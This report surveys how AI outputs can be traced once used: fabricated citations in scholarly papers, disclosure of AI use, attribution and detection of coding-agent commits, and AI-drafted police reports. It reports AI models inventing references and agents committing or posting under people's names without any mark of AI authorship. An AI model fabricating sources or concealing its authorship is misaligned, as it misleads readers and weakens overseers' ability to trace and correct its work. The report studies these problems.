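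| Describes the report in a meeting | Whatever someone writes down | Minutes or a recording |
| Reads it and stops worrying about the supplier | No text | What she says later, or a change in what she does |

If an employee retyped a whole paragraph exactly, a watermark would survive, but the word processor would record typing instead of a paste, so a lineage graph would show the paragraph as the employee's own work. In the last case, no marking method can help because there is nothing to test.

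### Access, use and reliance

Access means someone opened the report. Use means they put some of its text or data into other work. Reliance means they would have made a different decision without it.

A file server's log can show access, but not whether the reader got as far as the delivery rates. Matching text or a recorded paste can show use. The best evidence of reliance is usually a reason someone wrote down when they made the decision. A plan that changed soon after its author read the report is weaker evidence, because something else may have caused the change.

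A company that used only its file logs to decide whom to contact would reach an assistant who pasted the delivery rate into an appendix that nobody reads, but miss a director who relied on the figure after hearing it over the phone.

The company could ask everyone who signs a contract to name the two or three documents that mattered most. This takes a minute and produces evidence before anyone has a reason to shift blame. But people don't always know what influenced them, and some will list the documents they feel they should have read.

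Influence is easier to measure across many decisions than in one. Suppose 200 buyers are considering the supplier, and a random half receive the report with the wrong figure while the rest receive a corrected version. If 40 buyers who received the wrong figure choose the supplier, compared with 25 who received the corrected one, the error probably swayed about 15 people. The company could estimate the harm, but it couldn't tell which 15 of the 40 contracts to reopen.

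Occasionally, people can detect an output's influence because it was false in a distinctive way. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that AI models make up journals and archives, according to Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Users then look for records that don't exist. Someone who asks an archivist for the "Journal of International Relief" may not have copied any of the output into a document, but the request still suggests that the idea came from an AI model.

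### Invented references as a tracer

A distinctive false claim can help show where an output has gone. Report A gives the supplier's delivery rate as 97 per cent, but the true rate is 79 per cent, so any other document that says 97 very probably got the figure from report A, directly or indirectly. A correct figure would be much weaker evidence, since other people could have measured it themselves.

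Scholarly papers offer the largest natural experiment of this kind. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, with plausible authors and journals. Papers list their references in a fairly standard form, so researchers can search millions of papers for invented references.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections. It estimates that these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. In August, the share of references that were invented ranged from 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, a site for biology preprints (papers posted before peer review), to 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

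The group looked for each title in two large indexes, set aside web pages and other non-academic items, repaired badly extracted titles, and then tried Google Scholar. Some references still had no match, but ordinary mistakes can also make a reference impossible to find. The share without a match was fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so the group took that share as the normal level of error and counted only the excess as invented. If, for example, 1.0 per cent of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4 per cent had none in 2025, the group would estimate that 0.4 per cent of the 2025 references were invented.

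This method gives a total number of invented references but doesn't identify them. It also assumes that ordinary errors are as common as before. If authors now cite more sources that the indexes miss, the method overstates the increase. But the rate was higher in papers whose wording suggested AI help, which supports the group's interpretation.

Topaz and colleagues identified individual fabricated references in an audit published in *The Lancet* in 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, all with an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code for a publication. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that the audit counted a reference as fabricated only if its details did not match the work its identifier led to and its title appeared in no major database. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The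 share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 by early 2026.

The *Lancet* figure works out at about 4 fabricated references per 100,000, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive, PubMed Central, was 270 per 100,000 in August 2025. The *Lancet* audit included earlier years, when fabricated references were rarer, but that explains only a small part of the difference. It also left out about 28 million references that it couldn't check by identifier. Fabricated references are probably more common among those, because a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. As Practical Neurology notes, the audit estimated how many of its findings were correct but not how many fabricated references it missed. Its figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

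Poor measurement can also greatly inflate a count. In January 2026, a study of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17.0 per cent of their citations could not be traced. Its author, İlter, withdrew that result in November and reported in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) that his software had garbled many references while extracting them from PDF files. When he used the papers' source files instead, he found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14 per cent) were invented. The first version of his study had flagged none of them. Two of the 13 had the correct identifier of a real paper, so checking only the identifier would have seemed to confirm them.

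Checking by hand is more reliable but slow. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used software to check 2.2 million citations in papers from eight computing conferences and flagged 2,530. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking these by hand and judged 739 invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid citation averaged 0.89 per cent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. Some of the invalid citations were human errors, but the increase is consistent with the larger audits.

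### From one paper to the next

An invented reference often survives from one version of a paper to the next, and it can also spread to other papers. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there.

Researchers have measured spread much less well. According to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the *Lancet* audit's authors works, some of the fabricated references in the audit have already appeared in other articles and in systematic reviews, which combine the evidence on a medical question. The announcement gives no number.

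Google Scholar helps invented references spread. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes how the service can create an entry for a work it has never found, using only the references to it in other papers. The entry still shows a citation count. An author who searches for the title finds the entry, assumes the paper exists and cites it, which raises the count. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries had become much more common since 2024. They accepted a title as real if several papers consistently cited it, so their estimate would exclude an invented title that had spread widely enough.

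Tay's example is a nonexistent paper on data in education that had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI is probably not to blame for all of them. In 2017, Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* had already reported on an invented paper, supposedly from a journal that didn't exist either, with almost 400 citations.

Two papers can also share an invented reference without either having copied it from the other. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of what appears to be the same education paper. The study found that AI models build such references in predictable ways from real authors, journals and keywords, so two models could produce the same one separately. A shared chance error, such as the same wrong page number, would be better evidence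 of copying.

Texts that share an error may have taken it from a common source rather than from one another. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that gave the same wrong title for a real paper about a method called AugMix. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website for reviewing papers, returns this wrong title and may be the source of the error, though some authors may have copied it from earlier papers. If the button was the source, all 16 groups could have made the error without seeing one another's reference lists. A lineage graph based on matching text would then link the papers to one another and leave out the button.

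Automatic notifications sometimes reach the right person. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar alerted the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the title, which resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The alert worked much like W3C's pingback, except that the citing authors didn't have to cooperate. It could reach Cabanac only because the false reference included a real person's name.

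### A citation is not reliance

All these counts measure use, whether or not it mattered. An author may add an invented reference to a sentence that everybody in the field already accepts, and removing the reference would change nothing. Topaz told Retraction Watch, in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), that 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. In one paper, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated, so it is hard to see what supported its argument. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, criticised the audit for treating these cases alike.

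People can trace a false source through several citations to a decision without learning whether the decision depended on it. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake research articles. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified a review that cited at least five such articles. In January 2023, the US government cited the review in a rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attack. To show that the rule depended on the fake articles, an investigator would have to know which of the review's claims the officials used and whether the other evidence was enough on its own.

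### How carefully people check

Invented references also show how carefully people check a finished document, since anyone can look up a title in a few seconds. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 invented references that the detection company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had approved each paper.

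Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers helps explain this. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7 per cent said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80 per cent had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 41.5 per cent admitted to pasting reference entries without checking them. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the real figures may be worse.

Software can do some of the checking, but not all of it. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones, so someone using it would still have to look up 68 references by hand. References are also unusually easy to check because large public indexes list most real papers, while no such index exists for something like a supplier's delivery rate.

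### Why people don't say that they used AI

If a manager wrote "from an AI-generated report" beside the delivery rate in the board paper, the link would survive retyping and summarising. But people have a good reason to leave this out. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI than in those that didn't. Participants assessed supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

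The researchers attribute this mainly to a feeling that using AI for the task is not quite legitimate. The penalty persisted however the disclosure was worded and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use.

These experiments show why someone might keep quiet about using AI, but they don't measure how many people do. The police staff in Birmingham, who did not at first mention Copilot to the witness questioned by MPs, had a further reason to keep quiet because its use was unauthorised. Better evidence on ordinary behaviour comes from a course at Cornell Tech in New York, where students build interactive devices. The course allowed AI but required students to declare it. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared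 the online project folders of three classes.

| Class | Active project folders | Named an AI tool | Credited AI with a specific contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 58 | 0% | 0% |
| Autumn 2023 | 47 | 36% | 23% |
| Autumn 2025 | 60 | 66% | 42% |

Every group the researchers interviewed from the 2023 class had used AI, and most had used it more than they had declared. Barely a third of that year's folders named an AI tool. The interviews may not represent the whole class, but the difference suggests that many students did not follow the rule.

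By 2025, naming a tool was normal, but fewer than half of the folders connected AI with a particular piece of work. Even those statements were often vague. "Edited with AI" could mean that a student revised the code through many rounds or pasted in a single answer. The count of named tools may also include software that was part of the device, such as speech recognition, which is not evidence of who wrote the code.

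Parreira and colleagues don't think concealment is the main problem. A declaration works much better for an occasional act, such as asking a chatbot for one function, than for continuous help, where students can't easily separate their own contribution from the software's. The course itself supplied AI instruction files in 2025, so some AI involvement began before students had made any choice they could declare.

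### Should declarations be compulsory?

The case for requiring disclosure is that, when it is voluntary, people who admit using AI suffer for it while those who stay silent benefit. With a rule, everyone at least knows what to do, and an employer has grounds to act when someone hides AI use. A rule can also make declarations seem routine, and the share of Cornell folders that named a tool did rise while the rule stayed the same, although AI use was also growing.

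But the penalty in Schilke and Reimann's experiments did not depend on whether disclosure was voluntary. Someone who cares only about their reputation will do better by disclosing when

cost of disclosure < chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If people lose three times as much trust when their AI use is exposed as when they disclose it, they lose less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. For a retyped figure or a spoken summary, that chance is probably far lower. A rule that relies on self-reporting will therefore work worst where other methods of tracing have already failed.

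Lower trust is sometimes appropriate. A board that knows the delivery rate came from an unchecked AI report should trust the figure less, and ideally someone would phone the supplier's other customers. But the experiments found lower trust in the person who disclosed the AI use, which gives people a reason to stay silent and does not necessarily lead anyone to check the work.

A declaration that AI "helped with this document" is also nearly useless for tracing, because it doesn't identify an output. A note such as "Delivery rates from report SR-0412, version 2, not checked" would let the manufacturer find the board paper when it corrects the report, and would show the board what to check. Software could fill in the report number whenever someone pastes from a registered file, so the manager wouldn't have to remember to add it or be willing to. The manager would add only what the software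 can't detect, such as whether anyone had checked the figure. The note would still reveal the use of AI, so readers might trust the manager less.

People can't declare AI use they don't know about. A director who hears the AI-generated figure "97 per cent" from a colleague in a meeting may repeat it to the bank without declaring it, because as far as she knows the figure came from the colleague.

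## How well can AI-written code be traced once it is in use?

Programmers rarely have to rely on one another's memory to find out who changed a piece of code, because most use a version control system that automatically records every change to every line, with a name and a time. Code should therefore be the easiest kind of AI output to trace after an agent produces it.

Suppose the manufacturer also uses a coding agent, which writes a 26-line function to calculate each supplier's on-time delivery rate. A bug in the function counts cancelled orders as on-time deliveries.

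### Commits, trailers and git blame

Git, the most widely used version control system, keeps a project's files and their history in a repository. A programmer saves each finished change as a commit, which stores the new state of the files along with the author's name, the time and a short message. Each commit's identifier is a hash of the commit's contents and the previous commit's identifier, so the history forms a hash chain that makes later tampering detectable.

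*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues several ways coding agents can mark their commits. Some agents commit under their own account. More often, the commit carries the programmer's name and the agent adds a trailer, a line at the end of the message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". Agents also leave traces outside commits, such as in configuration files or pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into a project.

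Programmers can trace a line of code with git blame, a command that lists the commit that last changed each line of a file. An analyst at the manufacturer who notices the wrong delivery rates can run it on line 50, open the commit and see the agent's trailer. This takes a few seconds, and nothing like git blame exists for supplier report A.

The answer can still mislead the analyst. A trailer applies to a whole commit, so if the agent wrote 26 lines and a colleague added 200 more to the same commit, the trailer covers all 226. Git blame shows only the latest commit that changed each line. If the colleague later renames a variable on line 50, git blame shows his commit for that line, and she has to search older versions to find the agent's.

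### From a line to a conversation

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has drafted a standard called *Agent Trace* (2026) that is meant to record the authorship of each line of code. The standard is needed because git blame shows that a line changed, but not whether a human, an AI or both changed it, according to *Agent Trace* (2026), a short review of the draft by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Its supporters include Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules, according to *Agent Trace* (2026), a blog post by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

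A record for the delivery-rate function might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the function | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Format version, record number and time | 0.1.0; a long random number; 4 May 2026, 10:12 UTC | Yes |
| Revision | Identifier of the commit | No |
| Tool | Name and version of the coding agent | No |
| File and line range | rates.py, lines 42 to 67 | Yes |
| Contributor | "ai", with the model's name (the other options are "human", "mixed" and "unknown") | No |
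| Conversation | Web address of the exchange that produced the code | No |
| Content hash | Hash of the 26 lines | No |

The draft describes a lookup in three steps:

1. Run git blame to find the commit that last touched the line.
2. Find the trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range in the record that contains the line.

The range of code is linked to a conversation, and if the record includes that conversation's address, the analyst can read what the programmer asked for. She might learn that he never mentioned cancelled orders, or that he did and the agent ignored him. These mistakes have different remedies, and she can't tell them apart from the code alone.

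The lookup depends on fields that the draft makes optional. A record without a revision is valid, but the second step can't find it. If a record has no conversation address, it shows only that an AI wrote the line. Even a complete record usually points to the toolmaker's server. OpenAI's Codex, for example, links its pull requests to detailed traces of the agent's work, but Robbes and colleagues found that the links require a login and are not open to the public.

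The content hash lets software find code that has moved. If a programmer cuts the function out of one file and pastes it into another, the path and line numbers in the record are wrong, but the hash of the 26 lines stays the same unless somebody edits them. The draft's example uses a fast, short hash that suits searching but doesn't protect against tampering. The format also has no field for a signature, so somebody with access to the records could change "ai" to "human" without leaving a trace.

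Rebases are a harder problem. Programmers often work on separate copies of a project, and before merging they may "rebase" their work, which re-creates their commits on top of whatever colleagues have added in the meantime. Every re-created commit has a new identifier, even if the text of the change stays the same. A trace record made before the rebase still points to the old identifier, so the second step of the lookup fails. Many teams also "squash" a series of commits into one before merging, which can combine ten commits by an agent and three by a person under a single identifier.

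Both practices are routine, and the draft has no rule for either. Cursor expects different tools to try different solutions, which may shape later versions. Three approaches already exist:

- **A different identifier.** Jujutsu, a newer version control system, gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase, and Cursor lets records use it. This doesn't help the many teams that use Git.
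- **Rebuilding the records.** The makers of Git AI describe how their tool replays each new commit after a rebase and matches its lines to the original AI author. After a squash, it merges the records of all the combined commits.
- **Signing the contents.** Morrison, in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, proposes signing a hash of the project's files instead of the commit's identifier. The aim is for attribution to survive both operations. But a rebase usually brings in colleagues' changes to other files, which would alter that hash too, so the signature would probably survive only when the resulting files are identical.

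### How many agent commits carry a mark?

Commit records can fail to identify most AI-written commits, even when nobody is trying to hide the AI's role. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn a long proof in quantum computing into 126,367 lines of code that a computer can check. Language models generated all the code and all 2,778 commits. Only 788 of those commits (28.4 per cent) carry any mark of an agent, and the other 1,990 look like human work. Of the marked commits, 464 came from accounts with an agent's name, and 324 came from a person's account with an agent listed as co-author.

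This happened because, early in the project, agents ran on team members' own computers and by default committed with the Git credentials stored there. The team gave the agents separate accounts and commit trailers only later. Agents also posted 782 replies in review discussions under people's names. An auditor who relied on the marks would conclude that people made more than 70 per cent of the commits, although no person wrote any of the code.

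That percentage comes from one unusual project and could differ elsewhere, but broader surveys also find large gaps. Robbes and colleagues report that more than 40 per cent of projects with some sign of a coding agent have no mark of one on any commit. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it, but others have instruction files that prohibit the agent from signing commits.

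Toolmakers also treat the marks as optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its trailer off. In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three releases in a row. Copilot's recorded work could therefore rise or fall suddenly just because Microsoft changed the default.

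Researchers can also miss agents' work by searching for only one kind of mark. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that this can undercount an agent by a factor of up to 30. For example, Claude Code mostly signs as a co-author, so a search for agents' own accounts misses nearly all of its commits.

### Recognising agent code without a signature

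Commits might still reveal the agent when its marks are missing. Horikawa and colleagues studied this using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed the marks of five coding agents, trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others.

The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.859, which means that they score a random agent commit higher than a random human commit about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But when the detectors had to flag individual commits, the highest precision was 0.332, so about two out of three flagged commits counted as human.

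Precision was low mainly because agents wrote only 5.9 per cent of the commits in the test. It depends on three quantities:

precision = (r × s) / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

Here, s is the share of commits that agents wrote, r is the share of agent commits that the detector catches, and f is the share of human commits that it wrongly flags. The most precise detector caught 49.7 per cent of agent commits, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 6.3 per cent of human ones. The table applies these two rates to 1,000 commits, first with the real share of agent commits and then with equal numbers of agent and human commits.

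| | Agents wrote 5.9% | Agents wrote 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 59 | 500 |
| Agent commits flagged | 29 | 249 |
| Human commits | 941 | 500 |
| Human commits flagged | 59 | 31 |
| Precision | 33% | 89% |

In the first column, the detector examines 16 times as many human commits as agent commits, so a small error rate produces more wrong flags than right ones, even though the detector itself is no worse. A detector that does very well on a balanced test can therefore be nearly useless in an ordinary repository.

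A detector's precision can also rise simply because the code it looks for becomes more common. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged for 14 months. Over that time, Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3 to 10.8 per cent, and the detector's precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8 to 32 per cent, although it had become no better at telling Claude Code's commits from others. It caught at most about 9 per cent of Claude Code's commits in any later month.

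The measured precision may be too low, because any commit without a recognised mark counted as human. That rule would label 1,990 of the commits in Lu and colleagues' repository as human, and a detector that correctly flagged them as agent-written would be marked wrong. Nobody knows how many of the apparent false alarms were unmarked agent work.

A more serious weakness is that the detectors rely mostly on agents' commit messages. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median length of 72 words, compared with 10 for people's. Detectors given only the code did much worse, with an AUC of 0.716 at best. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, their main detector was barely better than chance for Claude Code, with an AUC of 0.543. A programmer could remove much of the evidence by telling an agent to keep its messages short.

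New agents are also a problem. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the detector that had been best overall scored 0.524 on that agent's code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better score, 97.2 per cent on a measure that combines precision and the share of cases caught. But its test only covered matching pull requests to one of five known agents, and did not include the possibility that a person or an unfamiliar agent had written them.

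Detection could help a team decide which unsigned commits to review first. It is too unreliable to establish who wrote a particular commit, which matters if the answer could affect someone's job or a legal claim. Horikawa and colleagues advise projects that need to know who wrote a commit to require disclosure and automatically check incoming code for the trailer. Such a check would catch forgotten trailers but not deliberate omissions.

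### From a security flaw back to an agent

Knowing who wrote a line is more useful when people can connect it to a harm. Software has good records of one kind of harm, because public databases list known security flaws, many with a number called a CVE. Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses these records to trace flaws back to AI tools:

1. It collects published security advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
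2. It runs git blame on the code that the fix changed, to find the commits that introduced the flaw.
3. It checks those commits for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools.
4. A language model studies the fix to understand the flaw, then judges whether the AI-signed commit caused it or merely touched the same file.

The project found 6 such CVEs published in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, which brought its total to 74, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The latest count on the project's website, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, is 78, of which 43 are critical or high in severity. That count covers advisories from May 2025 to 24 March 2026.

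These are minimum figures. The project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, told Infosecurity Magazine that the real number was probably five to ten times what his team could detect, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. He gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code. Its developers had removed most of the marks of AI use, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

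Zhao's estimate is a reasonable guess, extrapolated from what the team saw in projects like OpenClaw. Better marks would also not help with most of the advisories. Only 24 per cent of the 46,831 that the project scanned had a fix it could use, and without a fix there are no lines on which to run git blame.

The monthly rise is also hard to interpret. AI tools may have introduced flaws at a higher rate, or they may have written more code. Zhao said that Claude Code alone had accounted for over 4 per cent of public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in the previous month. More people may also have been looking for flaws. To compare AI-written code with human code, researchers would need to know how much of each was in use, and they cannot know that because of the missing marks.

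The list is an even worse guide to which tool is safest. Claude Code appears most often, but Zhao attributes this mainly to the signature it adds to its work, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. A company could improve its product's position on the list by removing the signature without changing the code. Schilke and Reimann found the same perverse incentive among people, who are trusted less when they admit to using AI.

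When the marks do survive, researchers can use them to trace a flaw from its introduction to its removal. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a case in hysteria2, an open-source project, where Copilot introduced code that might have let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. A later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed the code. Both commits carried a mark, so researchers could identify the tool used in each.

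### What happens to an agent's code afterwards?

Version control should also make it possible to trace a line of agent-written code forward to see what became of it. Several groups have tried this on a large scale, comparing how long agent and human code lasts before somebody changes or deletes it. Their results differ.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed the lines that people and agents added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Their software replayed each later commit to find which lines it touched, then checked the results with git blame. They report hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which agent and human lines of the same age change. A ratio above 1 means that agent lines change sooner.

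For all changes, the ratio was 1.11 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). The interval includes 1, so the study found no clear difference. For bug fixes, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of agent lines and 2.7 per cent of human lines.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found that human bug fixes follow AI commits less often than chance would predict. This is hard to reconcile with the obvious reading of the other study's result, that agents make more mistakes. The two studies used different data and methods, so their results might differ because of the code or because of how the researchers measured it.

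Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much estimates of code survival depend on how it is measured. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways that a careful researcher might have chosen. They varied nine choices, including how to follow a line that moves, whether a change in spacing counts and how long to track the code.

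For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, these choices decided the result.

| Choice | Option | Result for Devin's code |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with human code in all repositories | Treat every line as independent | 15 of 22 analyses found that it changed sooner |
| Comparing with human code in all repositories | Allow for links between lines in the same repository | 3 of 22 found that it changed sooner |
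| Comparing only within each repository | Any | No analysis found a difference |
| Deciding why a line changed | Keyword rules | It changed for different reasons from human code |
| Deciding why a line changed | Language models | No such difference |

The second row is more believable than the first. Suppose a programmer deletes a 5,000-line file that an agent wrote. If every line counts as independent, this one decision becomes 5,000 pieces of evidence that agent code doesn't last. Three positive results out of 22 were also no more than the researchers got when they randomly shuffled the "agent" and "human" labels.

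Some results depended little on the choices. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under almost every choice. People also made most of the later changes to agent code, however the group counted them.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the designs of five published studies on their own data and found that changing one choice in each design changed the result. With Xia and Miller's design, they also found no overall difference between agent and human code. The finding about corrections was less stable because it depended on the automated method used to identify bug-fix commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored about 0.7.

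Xia and Miller classified commits with rules first and used a language model only for unclear cases. Their classifier agreed closely with one author's labels on a sample of 100 commits, so it was probably better than plain keyword rules. Still, their ratio of 1.49 is less certain than the finding of no overall difference.

How long an agent's lines of code last is a poor guide to how long their effects last. Suppose a programmer tidies up the delivery-rate function and rewrites 20 of its 26 lines but keeps the rule that counts cancelled orders as on time. A line tracker would show that most of the agent's code is gone, although the bug is still there. If he instead fixed the bug by changing one line, the tracker would show that 25 of the 26 lines had survived.

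### Who runs the code, and what does it affect?

Git records changes to code, but not who runs it. If the manufacturer publishes its function, anyone can download it, and the repository's history will look the same whether nobody uses it or 10,000 companies do. Agent Trace also has no field for where code runs or who depends on it.

Copying code also removes the link to the agent. When a programmer at another company pastes the function into a project, that project's git blame attributes it to that programmer, and the original trailer stays in the first repository. A content hash would match an exact copy, but somebody could find the match only if they can search both repositories.

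Software bills of materials, which list the components in a finished program, help a little. The TODO Group, whose members run companies' open-source programmes, points to them as a tracing tool. If a component has a flaw, a company can search its lists for programs that contain it. This works for packages with a name and version, but not for 26 lines of pasted code. The lists also belong to the companies that use the software, so a component's author still can't see where it is used.

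The effects of running the code are harder still to trace. Suppose the manufacturer's function runs every night and feeds a ranking of suppliers, which the purchasing department used to drop two of them. The analyst who finds the bug can identify the commit, the agent and perhaps the conversation behind it, and list every later edit. But the repository has no record of the ranking or the two suppliers. To find them, she would need a lineage graph that records which version of the function produced each night's figures, and someone would have to remember that the department dropped the suppliers because of the ranking.

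## How do police, courts and hospitals keep track of AI-drafted documents?

Police forces, courts and hospitals kept careful files long before AI. A police report, a court order and a doctor's note each have a date and a named author, and somebody usually has a legal duty to keep them. But the file normally holds only the finished document, without a history of changes like the one in Git.

Tracking how a document was drafted mattered less when the person who signed it had also written it. If software wrote the first draft, a later reader may want to know which words came from the software, which came from the signer, and what source material the software used.

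| | Police reports | Court orders | Medical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone keep the first draft? | Axon's Draft One discarded it in 2025; California now requires police to keep it | Usually not, since drafts are private to the judge's staff | Depends on the hospital's software |
| Does anyone keep the source recording? | Yes, for a time, as body-camera footage | Sometimes there is a transcript of the hearing | Depends on the hospital and its supplier |
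| Can readers see what the human changed? | Only by comparing the report with the first draft | No | Only if the software saves the draft as a separate version |
| Can later users tell that AI was involved? | Only if the report has a notice, as California requires | Rarely, unless an error leads someone to ask | Only if the software adds a label |

### Police reports from body-camera audio

Draft One, a product of the American company Axon, turns the sound from officers' body cameras into police reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group usually called the EFF, studied it through manuals, emails and other public records and published its findings in July 2025. The process has four steps:

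1. A version of ChatGPT writes a narrative from the recorded speech. It does not use the video.
2. The draft includes gaps in brackets where the officer should add what the recording missed. The officer can fill these in or just delete them.
3. The officer corrects the draft and signs a statement that they used Draft One, reviewed the text and made it match their memory.
4. The officer copies the text into the police report. When they close the window, the draft disappears.

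Suppose an officer asks a driver whether he knew the car he was driving was stolen. The driver says "yeah" a few times while the officer is talking, only to show that he is listening, and the report records this as an admission. EFF warns of this kind of misreading. The audio can show what the driver said, but not whether the software or the officer turned it into a confession. The distinction matters because the software may have made the same mistake in other reports, whereas a change by the officer would put his honesty in doubt.

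Axon chose not to keep the AI draft. One of its product managers told a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". In a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon said that Draft One mirrors the way police already write reports, in which only the final, approved version is saved, and that officers remain responsible for every word. Another Axon employee said that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save each draft.

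EFF replies that a word processor has one author, whereas a Draft One report has two, the software and the officer. That seems right. Axon's argument is stronger on the accuracy of a single report, since the footage is better evidence than any draft. But the footage can't show whether officers correct the software's mistakes or approve whatever it writes. Axon had told one police department about a bug that had at least three times let officers get round the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

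Police departments also had trouble identifying which reports officers had written with Draft One. Axon's logs showed when an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but a supervisor had to check the logs one officer or one report at a time. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told a Politico reporter in 2024 that they couldn't search for such reports, and gave EFF the same answer six months later.

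The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 AI-written reports from a period of about four months. Staff could find them by searching for "draft one" because the office required a sentence at the bottom of each report saying that AI had written it. Such a sentence is a crude label, but it stays in the text when a report is copied between records systems, while hidden metadata is often lost.

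Axon could list AI-drafted reports when some of its police customers could not, which is unusual for a supplier. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon employee wrote that the company tracked these reports internally, and exported the data for them.

### California's rule on first drafts

In October 2025 California passed a law, SB 524, that deals with several of these complaints. Under the text that CalMatters (2025) reproduces, a police agency that uses AI to write an official report must:

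- name each AI program in the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it;
- have the officer sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
- keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report;
- keep an audit trail for the same period, showing who used the AI and which footage it worked from.

The law defines the first draft as the version "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Anyone with access to both that draft and the final report can see which words the officer added, removed or left alone. In the stolen-car example, a defence lawyer could quickly check whether the confession was already in the draft. Draft One, as EFF described it in July 2025, could not have complied with the law because it did not keep the draft.

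Kate Chatfield, who heads California's association of public defenders, argued for the law in a State Senate press release. She said that "police narratives become the default truth" even when they contain errors. This is a good reason to keep the draft, since most people who read a report never watch the footage.

Under the same law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, so officers do not have to answer for a sentence that the software wrote and they deleted.

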